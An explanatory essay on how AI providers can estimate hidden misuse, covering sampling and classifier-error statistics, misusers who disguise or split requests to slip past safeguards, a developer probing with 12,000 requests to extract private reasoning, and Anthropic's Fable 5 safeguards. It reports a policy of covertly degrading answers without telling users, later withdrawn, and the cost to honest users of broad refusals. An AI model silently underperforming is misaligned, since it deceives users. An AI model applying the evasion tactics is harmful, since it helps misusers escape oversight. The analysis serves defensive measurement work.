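Dividing by p, an image's chance of being sampled, corrects for the deliberate imbalance in the sample. An image with a tenth of the usual chance of being sampled counts ten times as much. In three policy areas, using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

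Weighting the sample too heavily toward high risk scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. With weights that extreme, one violation with a low score can dominate the estimate. When the researchers made the risk scores much worse at separating violations from ordinary images, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate's bias stayed below 0.3%. A provider can therefore use a mediocre classifier to choose which conversations to read, as long as every conversation has some chance of being selected.

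### Letting a model do the reading

Pinterest samples between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of the three areas, far more than people could label, so a language model labels them and people check a random part of the sample. The company reports that this cut the cost more than tenfold. Labelling with a model also brings back the problem of false positives. If 1 in 1,000 items is a violation and the model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, about half of the items it flags are harmless, and the measured rate is nearly double the true one.

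Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The derivation is short, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows. Flags come from misuse that the model catches and from permitted use that it wrongly flags, so

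flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence),

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Medical statisticians use the term specificity for 1 minus the false-positive rate. If a model with 80% recall and 99% specificity flags 1.2% of the unclassified share, the formula gives 0.2/79, or about 0.25%. That would be about 5,000 of the 2 million conversations, although the model flagged 24,000.

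The result depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | False-positive rate | Estimated misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.51% |
| 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 98.6% | 1.4% | −0.25% |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in the false-positive rate could double the estimate or reduce it to zero. To measure the rate to within 0.2 points, the provider would need about 9,500 conversations that people have confirmed as harmless. Recall matters much less, since lowering it from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only to 0.34%.

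Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a shop's or film site's catalogue. For the film data, specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points to a second problem. When a judge is barely better than chance, the denominator, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator.

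Even with a bigger test set, a provider can use the wrong error rates. The formula requires the rates for the unclassified share, which consists largely of the conversations that are hardest to judge. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues tested, for instance, wrongly flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. If a provider used the rate for coding prompts when its unclassified share was mostly security questions, it would count many innocent security testers as misusers. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure error rates on a random part of the same sample that the model labels. As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, and in the example above the rate is more than eight tenths.

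Prediction-powered inference avoids error rates altogether. People label a random sample, the model labels both that sample and all the other traffic, and the estimate is

misuse rate found by people + λ × (model's flag rate on all traffic − model's flag rate on the people's sample),

where the analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose that people find 0.2% misuse in their sample, and that the model flags 1.5% of the sample but 1.2% of all unclassified traffic. The sample evidently contains more suspicious conversations than average, so with λ at 0.17 the estimate comes down to 0.15%. The model can only adjust what people found, and a bad model does little damage. It may also do little good. With the recall and specificity of the earlier example, 0.17 is about the best value for λ, and the margin of error shrinks by only about 7% compared with ignoring the model,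 because most of its flags are false.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A provider can do the same with two detectors:

total misuse = (cases found by the first × cases found by the second) / cases found by both.

Suppose one detector finds 500 confirmed cases and another finds 400, with 250 cases in common. The second detector finds half of the first detector's cases. If it also finds half of all cases, there are 800 in total. Together the detectors find 650 different cases, so both would have missed the other 150.

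The estimate assumes that because the second detector caught half of the first detector's cases, it caught half of all cases. This holds only if a case caught by the first detector is as likely as any other to be caught by the second. If another 1,200 cases are disguised in a way that neither detector can recognise, the true total is 2,000, but the counts do not change and the estimate is still 800. Detectors with the same training data or underlying model tend to miss the same cases, so the method usually gives too low a figure. It can also give too high a figure, because two detectors that specialise in different harms will catch few of the same cases even if together they miss almost nothing.

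False positives can also inflate the estimate. If 100 of each detector's cases are mistakes that the other did not make, the correct counts are 400 and 300, still with 250 in common, and the estimate drops from 800 to 480. Reviewers must therefore confirm the cases before anyone calculates the estimate.

The overlap that Zhang and colleagues measured between Claude's self-assessment and a stronger classifier is a poor basis for this estimate, because the two probably miss many of the same cases. A provider would do better to pair sources that rely on different evidence, such as a text classifier and outside tips. At Pinterest, measured prevalence correlates only weakly with user reports, which suggests that the two detect different violations.

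### Learning from confirmed cases alone

Often a provider has a pile of confirmed misuse and a far larger pile of conversations that nobody has checked, with no confirmed harmless ones. Elkan and Noto (2008) showed in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that this can be enough. One trains a classifier to predict whether a conversation is in the confirmed pile, which is a different thing from whether it is misuse. If reviewers have confirmed a random fraction c of all misuse, then for any conversation

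probability of misuse = probability of being in the confirmed pile / c.

A provider finds c by averaging the classifier's scores over confirmed cases that were not in the training data. Suppose the provider has confirmed 10,000 cases of misuse among 20 million conversations, and the average score is 0.25. It has then found a quarter of the misuse, so the total is 40,000 cases and 30,000 remain among the unchecked conversations. A conversation with a score of 0.1 has a 40% chance of being misuse (0.1 / 0.25).

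That number depends on two assumptions, both doubtful here. One is that reviewers found misuse at random, but in practice they find the crude attempts. A ransomware request in plain words may have an even chance of being confirmed, while a disguised one has almost none, so the method will estimate c from the crude cases and miss most of the disguised ones.

The second assumption is that misuse and permitted use never look alike. If all the misuse were messages like the database-wiping request, where only 3 in 10 senders are intruders, the average score of confirmed cases would be 0.075 instead of 0.25, even though reviewers had found a quarter of the misuse. The provider would then estimate about 133,000 cases when there were 40,000. This error and the one from the first assumption shift the estimate in opposite directions, and the provider cannot tell from the data which is larger.

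### How social media platforms measure prevalence

Large platforms settled on random sampling several years ago. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta defines prevalence as the estimated share of content views that were of violating content. The company samples views and has reviewers label the content. Its first published figure for hate speech on Facebook, in late 2020, was 10 or 11 views in every 10,000. For rarer violations, such as terrorist propaganda, the samples contain too few cases for an estimate, so Meta has given only an upper limit, typically 0.05% of views.

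YouTube similarly estimates its violative view rate by sending a sample of videos to reviewers. The rate is the share of video views that go to videos that break the site's rules, excluding spam. The estimate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16% to 0.18%.

Both measures include violations that the platform's own systems missed, which a count of removals does not. An AI provider could use the same method but would need a unit other than views. Weighting by views makes sense for a post that a million people may see, but most AI conversations have one reader. A provider also needs a separate rate for each kind of harm, because one conversation that produces working ransomware matters more than a thousand rude stories. An overall rate can hide a high rate in one category. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, which estimates how common hate speech is on Twitter in each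 of several languages, points out that nobody experiences the pooled figure, because most people read mainly one language. Similarly, if requests for penetration testing made up 1% of a provider's unclassified share and 5% of them were misuse, they would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

Measurement also reveals disagreements about the rules. Dobi and colleagues found that the items their model wrongly labels as violations are rarely innocent and usually fall close to the policy line. They report that day-to-day changes in many policy areas come less from sampling error than from how the model interprets the policy and from shifts in what people post. More sampling does not reduce the changes from those two sources. When a widely viewed item is repeatedly labeled a violation, experts decide whether the policy is unclear, a new threat has appeared, or the model made a mistake.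 An AI provider could sort its own unexpected results the same way, since unclear policy corresponds to contested usage and a new threat to unfamiliar usage.

Pinterest uses the labels from this system only for measurement and does not act against users based on them. It keeps its absolute prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential.

### What a clean rescan can show

Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons classifiers had never run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, so it had to estimate misuse in traffic it had not been monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed the gap. According to The Next Web, it lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched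 off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. Anthropic therefore had no enforcement record and had to go back to the raw transcripts.

As described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of these transcripts, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 62 that came neither from Anthropic's own teams nor from red-teaming. According to a footnote in the risk report, a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of the vendors before April 2026, and The Next Web adds that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in such a role would have had a perfect excuse for asking about weapons, so a careful misuser would have been best hidden in the red-teaming transcripts. Staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts, chosen at random. They found no misuse in the 30, but at 95% confidence there could still be as many as 34 cases among the 378, assuming a reader could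 tell a genuine red-teamer from a pretend one.

For the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag, everything depends on its recall, and The Next Web's account gives no figure for that. Leave aside red-teaming and Anthropic's own staff, and suppose that the scan had the same chance of catching each misuse transcript, independently of the others. If it caught none, the largest number of such transcripts consistent with that result at 95% confidence is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − recall), rounded down:

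| Recall of the scan | Most misuse transcripts consistent with finding none |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

If recall is good, the clean result is strong evidence, and it probably rules out widespread, open requests for help with a weapon. But recall is rarely the same for every kind of request. It may be 80% or more for a plain question about growing a pathogen and close to zero for one disguised as routine laboratory work, so the scan sets no useful limit on the number of disguised requests.

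Estimating the misuse from a random sample of unflagged exchanges would take an impractical amount of reading. If people read 3,000 exchanges and found no misuse, there could still be about 133,000 cases. Lowering that limit to 100 would require reading about 4 million. Capture-recapture fails too, because it divides by the number of cases that both detectors found, which is zero when neither finds any. It would be better to measure the scan's recall directly. Anthropic could mix disguised test conversations into the transcripts and count how many the scan flags. It could also use the red-teaming itself, since the people who did it know which harmful requests they made and how they disguised them.

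Anthropic has run one large scan that included a modest check of this kind. After discovering incidents in which models under test had internet access, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The scan found all four incidents that the company already knew about. Four incidents are too few to establish high recall, because a scan with a recall of only 47% would still find all four one time in twenty. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any unknown ones, as the known cases were in Elkan and Noto's problem.

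Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap on the contractor platforms raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument doesn't depend on Sonnet 5's recall, but it assumes that helping someone build a weapon takes a long exchange. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that assumption in general, because a group may be stuck on one or two specific problems and a single answer could be enough.

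The same commentary agrees with Anthropic that the possibility of other gaps like this one is the more serious worry. The company's earlier search for transcripts with internet access had also missed a whole set, which contained a fourth incident. Every estimator in this section applies only to the traffic the provider samples from. For eleven months, a prevalence estimate based on Anthropic's classifier logs would have left out 133 million exchanges, and its margin of error would not have reflected the omission. A provider can guard against this by comparing the number of conversations available for sampling with an independent count, such as one used for billing or for tracking computing load.

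## Why misuse moves into the unclassified share

Even an estimate that covers all of a provider's traffic goes out of date, because misusers respond to what the provider watches. Criminologists call it displacement when police concentrate on one place and crime moves elsewhere. Misuse of AI can move the same way, from closely watched kinds of usage to less watched ones.

### The misuser's choice

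Suppose a misuser can either ask openly for help or disguise the request as permitted use. The provider catches open misuse with probability d1 and disguised misuse with probability d2. A misuser who gets caught pays a penalty, such as losing an account, and disguise costs k in time, skill or less useful answers. The expected costs are:

- open misuse: d1 × penalty
- disguised misuse: k + d2 × penalty

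Disguise therefore pays when

k < (d1 − d2) × penalty.

With d1 at 0.9, d2 at 0.05 and a penalty of 100, misusers do better to disguise a request if the disguise reduces their payoff by less than 85. If the provider improves its classifier until d1 is 0.99, that limit rises to 94. Some misusers who used to ask openly now do better to disguise their requests, even though disguised requests are no harder to catch than before.

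This can cause the provider to catch less misuse overall. Suppose 1,000 misusers all want the help too much to give up, and the effort they need to disguise their use is spread evenly between 0 and 100.

| d1 | d2 | Misusers who disguise | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 450 | 298 | 702 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 850 | 178 | 822 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 940 | 106 | 894 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 400 | 740 | 260 |

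The provider would score better in the third row than in the second on any test of open misuse, but it catches about 70 fewer people. Raising d2 to 0.5 while leaving d1 at 0.9 more than quadruples the number caught, partly because fewer misusers then bother to hide.

The even spread of costs is invented, and it makes the effect large. If every disguise cost less than 45, all the misusers would already have moved when d1 reached 0.5, so later improvements would move nobody. The table also counts each disguised misuser as a complete failure, although disguise takes effort and may lead to worse help.

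### When misusers give up

A misuser gives up only if the gain is smaller than the loss from each route. Suppose open misuse brings a total loss of 90 and disguised misuse a total loss of 15, of which 10 comes from the disguise itself. Then only people who stand to gain less than 15 give up. Raising d1 to 0.99 deters nobody else, because the loss from disguised misuse is still 15. Raising d2 to 0.3 increases that loss to 40 and also deters everyone who stands to gain between 15 and 40.

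Random audits can raise d2, and identity checks can raise the penalty by making it harder for a banned user to come back. A higher penalty does little while d2 stays low. Doubling the penalty to 200 raises a misuser's expected loss from the disguised route only from 15 to 20, but it doubles the most a misuser would give up for a disguise, from 85 to 170.

If the provider blocks a request instead of closing the account later, the misuser's penalty also includes losing the gain from the request. Even someone with unlimited spare accounts who values the help at 50 would therefore find a disguise worth up to 42.5.

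All this rests on four premises, and any of them could be false:

- Misusers compare the costs of different routes.
- They can find out which usage the provider watches less.
- Disguise really does lower the chance of getting caught.
- Disguise costs less than it saves.

### Spammers who anticipate the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tested how much damage this kind of adaptation can do to a spam filter. In the paper's game, a spammer finds the lowest-cost change that would get a message past the filter, and makes it only if the cost is less than the value of getting through. This is the rule above with d1 = 1 and d2 = 0.

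The researchers used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter added up the evidence from each word. The spammer gained 20 points for getting a message through and lost 1 for each word added, so it could pad a message with up to 20 harmless words without a net loss. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before padding and all 481 afterwards.

A second filter was designed to account for the padding and missed only 93. For each message, it added up the probabilities of the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into that one. It also cleared the two legitimate messages that the first filter had flagged. Those messages looked like undisguised spam, which a spammer would rarely send. Similarly, once skilled misusers have learned to hide, a blunt request for a hacking tool is weaker evidence of misuse than before, though careless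 misusers will still send some.

Anticipating the spammer's changes worked less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. The ordinary filter missed 408 messages, and the filter that expected the substitutions missed 164. Both results also assume that each side knows the other's costs, which Dalvi and colleagues say is unlikely in practice. An AI provider may not even know what its misusers want.

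When the researchers ran the game for many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that spammers used heavily became suspicious, so spammers dropped them, and after a while the same words looked harmless again. If misusers of AI behave similarly, a provider that measures d2 only once will soon have the wrong figure.

### What honest users pay

In the spam game, only the spammer alters anything, but *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) lets everyone respond to the classifier, including honest people. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other player, Contestant, can then change what Jury sees, and does so if acceptance is worth more than the effort or expense of the change. Jury wants to classify people correctly by what they were like before the change.

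In their example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose that 100 books is the right cut-off, a book costs 1 and a place is worth 20. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, households with 81 to 99 books will buy enough to reach it. The school can prevent this by publishing a cut-off of 119. A household with 100 books will then buy the other 19, but a household with 99 would have to spend 20, the full value of the place, and so has nothing to gain.

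The school now makes no mistakes, but every deserving household with between 100 and 118 books has to buy books it doesn't need. Similarly, when an AI provider demands more evidence from everybody because some people fake it, honest users may have to reword requests, collect documents or explain their work at length. The student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study, for instance, had fewer requests refused when the researchers removed true statements about authorisation. A user who notices this can game the classifier for a legitimate purpose by leaving such statements out.

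Other honest users lose access. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate biologists, but considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic. The company says the alternative was to hold back the whole model while it improved the classifier, which would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The best rule is hard to calculate in general. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the end state and a value for the starting one. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that even a more modest goal, a rule that no small change would improve,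 is intractable in the worst case under a standard assumption. Worst cases may be rare in practice, but a provider should probably expect to keep correcting its rules rather than find a permanent solution.

### Cash deposits, taxes and bunching

The same behaviour occurs in banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and some people split larger sums into smaller deposits to avoid the report. This is a crime even if they earned the money honestly. But a shop that takes in $9,000 a day also makes deposits below $10,000, so the size of a deposit doesn't show whether the customer is hiding anything.

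Economists look for a similar pattern, called bunching, in tax records. Bunching occurs when unusually many people report incomes at or just below the threshold where a higher rate or a new obligation begins. To measure it, economists fit a smooth curve to the number of taxpayers at incomes further from the threshold, then count how many more people are near it than the curve predicts.

A provider could apply this method to its classifier's scores. If the curve predicts 1,000 conversations with scores just below the threshold and there are 1,400, the excess of 400 would suggest that users are adjusting requests until they pass. Not all 400 would necessarily be misuse, because honest users also reword requests after a wrongful block. The method would also miss the best-disguised misuse, because requests that look completely ordinary score far below the threshold.

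### Facebook's borderline content

Social media posts can cluster near the limit of what is allowed for a different reason. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a press call that people engage more with posts as they get closer to what the rules prohibit, and that this seemed to be true wherever the company drew its lines (Facebook, 2018). In a longer note from the same day, released in correspondence by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020), he added that people do this even when they say afterwards that they dislike the posts. His examples include revealing photographs that fall short of nudity and offensive posts that fall short of hate speech. Neither document gives the size of the effect.

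Facebook responded by showing borderline posts to fewer people the closer they came to breaking its rules. Zuckerberg argued that moving the line between allowed and prohibited posts would not solve the problem, because posts would then gather near the new line.

The remedy works only if the drop in distribution outweighs the rise in engagement. If each step towards the line raised engagement per viewer by 10%, Facebook would need to cut the number of viewers by more than 9% at each step to remove the reward. A badly chosen reward can make things worse. Dang (2021) describes a Wall Street Journal report that another change to Facebook's ranking, meant to promote "meaningful social interaction", ended up rewarding outrage. According to a policy page that Meta, Facebook's parent company, updated in July 2025, the company still reduces the distribution of borderline posts, and the reductions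 can depend on the poster's past violations and on how confident its systems are.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. People who post near Facebook's line want an audience, may never think about detection, and stay within the rules, whereas a disguised request for malware breaks the rules however harmless it looks. But a similar remedy is useful in both cases. When a provider gives full help on one side of a threshold and none on the other, a misuser can gain a lot from a small change in wording. If help declines gradually as suspicion rises, the misuser gains less from each small change.

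### Misusers who hid and misusers who didn't

Much of the public evidence on AI itself comes from one company, Anthropic. In August 2026, while explaining its biology restrictions, the company said that sophisticated actors know how to exploit the ambiguity of biological research to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary science, but it gave no cases. Its misuse report a month later described several dozen operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and these allow a rough test of the four premises.

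Some misusers clearly compared the safeguards on different models. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, were collecting answers from American models to train their own. According to Anthropic, they gave up on Claude Fable after its cybersecurity safeguards spoiled their results, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker. Separately, a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals did all the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked it. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave the researcher mostly clerical help. If so, the researcher still got much less help than the stronger models could have provided.

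Others made little attempt to hide. Someone in Bangladesh mass-produced false political stories with a program they had named "fake_news_3.py", and rotated through 29 accounts to deal with the risk of a ban. Analysts working for Chinese security bodies openly told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. They may have been careless, or they may have found that Claude rarely objected to this kind of work and so had little need for a disguise. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated.

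Misusers can also learn what a provider watches. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a classifier secret is not a robust defence, because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. One AI developer in Anthropic's report did this on a large scale, sending more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different approach, to see which would make Claude reveal its private reasoning. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a much larger campaign. A single user with one account could not sustain so many failures, so organised groups can learn what a provider watches more easily than individuals can.

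Some evidence suggests that disguise lowers the chance of getting caught, but it is incomplete. One Iranian user was building tools to steal passwords and spy on people. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, so the size of the difference is unknown. Refusal rates also don't measure detection, because a misuser can be refused and still keep the account.

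In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Anthropic eventually found the operation, but the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the deception and the payment scheme were not visible in any single exchange.

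Disguising misuse as legitimate work does not help if the provider restricts that work too. With nearly all biology blocked on Fable 5, a misuser gained nothing by making a question about a weapon look like vaccine research. They would have needed a disguise unrelated to biology, or a different model. On less restricted models, two researchers redesigned toxins and venoms with little interference from the biology classifier. Anthropic had designed that classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so it let the work through as intended.

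The premise about what misusers stand to lose depends heavily on the penalty, which is often small. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The operators were back within days. A political hacker described elsewhere in the report worked for a month on access keys stolen from paying customers, who stood to lose their own access if the provider noticed the abuse. People like these have little reason to fear a ban, but they still have a reason to disguise requests that the provider would otherwise block, as in the earlier calculation with spare accounts.

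The biology cases are also weaker evidence of misuse than they first appear. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names partly for that reason. Anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, whether for weapons or for cancer research. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though a few had notable dual-use potential. The scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

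### Why the published cases cannot settle it

Anthropic can only describe the operations it detected. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists the investigating team's sources as detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. A larger Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 has the same limit, because the company's automated safeguards or investigators had already found every account.

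The table of 1,000 misusers shows that detected cases can be misleading. In the second row, 85% of misusers disguise their requests, but only about 43 of the 178 the provider catches do, or 24%. Anyone who studied only the caught group would conclude that most misusers don't disguise their requests. Anthropic's September report has a second bias in the opposite direction, because its notable and novel cases probably involve more skill than usual. Readers can't tell from the report which bias is larger.

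A provider could test for displacement by applying a better classifier for open misuse to a randomly chosen half of its accounts, then having people read random samples from the unclassified share of both halves. If misuse in the unclassified share became more common only in the half with the new classifier, the classifier would be the likely cause. Someone with accounts in both halves might move their misuse to the half without the new classifier, which would make the result less clear, so the provider should keep accounts it knows are linked in the same half.

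For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misuse from 0.2% to 0.3% of unclassified conversations, reviewers would need to read about 39,000 conversations from each half. At five minutes each, that is roughly 6,500 hours of work. Detecting a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% would take less than a third as much reading. No provider appears to have published such a comparison, so the size of the effect in AI usage is unknown.

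## Allowing, blocking or answering with a weaker model

Nobody yet knows how much misuse a stricter classifier pushes elsewhere, but a provider still has to respond to every request it cannot classify, usually within seconds. It has six main options.

| Response | What an honest user loses | What a misuser gets | When it costs least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Nothing | Full help | Misuse is very unlikely, or other tools would help just as much |
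| Allow and log | Some privacy | Full help, with a risk of later detection | The harm builds up slowly enough for the provider to step in |
| Ask for context | Time and effort | Full help after a good lie | The reply is hard to fake, or it narrows the task |
| Limited answer | The risky details | General information | Most honest users can do without those details |
| Fallback | Some quality | A weaker model's help | The weaker model is much worse at the harmful task than at the honest one |
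| Refuse | The whole answer | Nothing | Misuse is likely or the harm extreme, and even weak help is dangerous |

Needless restrictions burden honest users. When a provider wrongly helps an intruder, most of the harm falls on outsiders, such as a company whose ledger the intruder wipes. The provider may never hear about that harm, but it loses customers when it restricts too much, so commercial pressure favours allowing doubtful requests.

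OpenAI relied heavily on logging when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced security skills by default. OpenAI monitored the accounts, and people who often used the riskier skills had to verify their identity to keep using them. This approach spares most honest users any trouble, but it can't undo the harm from a single dangerous answer.

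When asked for context, an attacker can simply claim to be authorised, as described earlier, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. A question is more useful when the reply narrows the task. If the user in the offboarding conversation replies that the agent should delete only the test copies, it can do that and leave the ledger alone, and an intruder gains little by giving the same reply.

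A limited answer leaves out the dangerous part. In OpenAI's published example for GPT-5.5, the default model declines to write a working attack on a known software flaw and instead offers a scanner for affected versions, rules for searching logs, and a write-up of the flaw's impact and how to fix it. The version for verified users writes the attack and a vulnerable server to try it on. The limited answer gives an administrator most of what they need to find out whether a server is at risk, but it is almost no use to a tester who has to prove that the attack works.

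### What a weaker model can fix

A fallback costs less than a refusal only if the weaker answer is still useful to honest users without being very useful to misusers. Let m be the share of the harm that remains when a misuser gets the weaker model's answer, and let b be the share of an honest user's loss from a refusal that remains when they get that answer. With M as the harm of fully helping a misuser and B as the harm of a wrongful refusal, the expected costs are:

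- allow: p × M
- fallback: p × m × M + (1 − p) × b × B
- refuse: (1 − p) × B

Suppose M is 1,000 and B is 10, as before, and m is 0.1 and b is 0.2. Fallback then has a lower expected loss than allowing or refusing when p is between about 0.0022 and 0.074. For a flagged conversation in the worked example, where p is 0.0079, the expected loss is 7.9 for allowing, 9.9 for refusing and 2.8 for fallback. It would be 2 for a perfect human review, but the user would have to wait.

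Fallback produces the smallest loss of the three options for some value of p only if m + b is less than 1. If the weaker model halves the value of the answer to everyone, m and b are both 0.5, and the loss from fallback is the average of the losses from allowing and blocking. Ambiguous requests may not meet the condition, because a hired tester and a thief want the same attack code and a weaker model may fail them equally. Fallback is more useful when a classifier has flagged somebody who is only fixing a bug, or when an attack must work completely to do damage but an honest user can benefit from a partial answer.

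If a misuser can already use the weaker model, or one like it, answering with that model adds no harm, and refusing would only hurt honest users.

### Severity and what the model adds

The same reasoning applies to the stronger model. Its help does harm only to the extent that the misuser could not have managed without it, so

M = damage × (chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best other tool).

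Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much the second factor can vary. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. In a test on the Firefox browser with several of its defences removed, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. When the task was to reproduce known flaws from a description, the scores were 83.8% and 78.1%. If a misuser's best alternative is Opus 4.8 and success would do the same damage in both cases, wrongly helping with the exploit adds about 14 times as much expected harm as wrongly helping to reproduce the flaw.

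The best default therefore changes greatly with M, as the table shows for the same values of B, m and b.

| M | Allow if p is below | Refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.074 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000022 | 0.00008 |

Between the two limits, answering with a weaker model does the least harm. In the bottom row of the table, even the unflagged conversations from the worked example fall in this range. Anthropic did something similar when it sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model.

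If every provider compares its model with other tools and allows whatever its rivals allow, they may all keep giving help that each would restrict if the others did.

### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Anthropic had given an earlier model of the same class only to selected security organisations, because that model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Developers who had connected their own software to the model got an error and a reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

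Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, a band it calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A safety margin catches misuse that a classifier would otherwise narrowly miss, and it makes disguising a request less effective. Suppose that dangerous requests score above 70 out of 100 and that a typical disguise lowers a score by 20. With a threshold of 70, a dangerous request that would score 80 undisguised scores 60 and gets through. With a threshold of 50, dangerous requests are blocked even with that disguise, but so is every honest request that scores between 50 and 70.

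Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets a user into the margin but no further. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. In the example, a universal jailbreak would lower scores by far more than 20, and no practical margin would be wide enough to stop it.

Published figures for the share of usage the safeguards affected range from 0.03% to over a third because they measure different things. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards as a whole triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Fortune (2026) reported the same result as at least 95% of sessions running entirely on Fable 5. The 0.03% figure was an estimate for limits on AI-development requests alone, and the highest figures come from tests with many science and security questions.

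Anthropic did not publish the share of queries that were flagged, and it can't be calculated from the share of sessions. It would be far below 5% if each affected session had one flagged request among many, but it could be above 5% if those sessions were unusually long and full of flagged requests. The session figure dates from launch day, so it must describe early users rather than the general public. Because misuse is rare, nearly all the affected sessions probably came from honest users.

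### The limits that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with a further restriction, on requests to help develop frontier AI models. The model would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not notify users, according to the original wording preserved in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations and slightly adjusting its weights. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

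Researchers found the passage within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and argued that it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it anti-science. Some critics were safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. The day after the launch, the company apologised and told Goldman that it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like the others.

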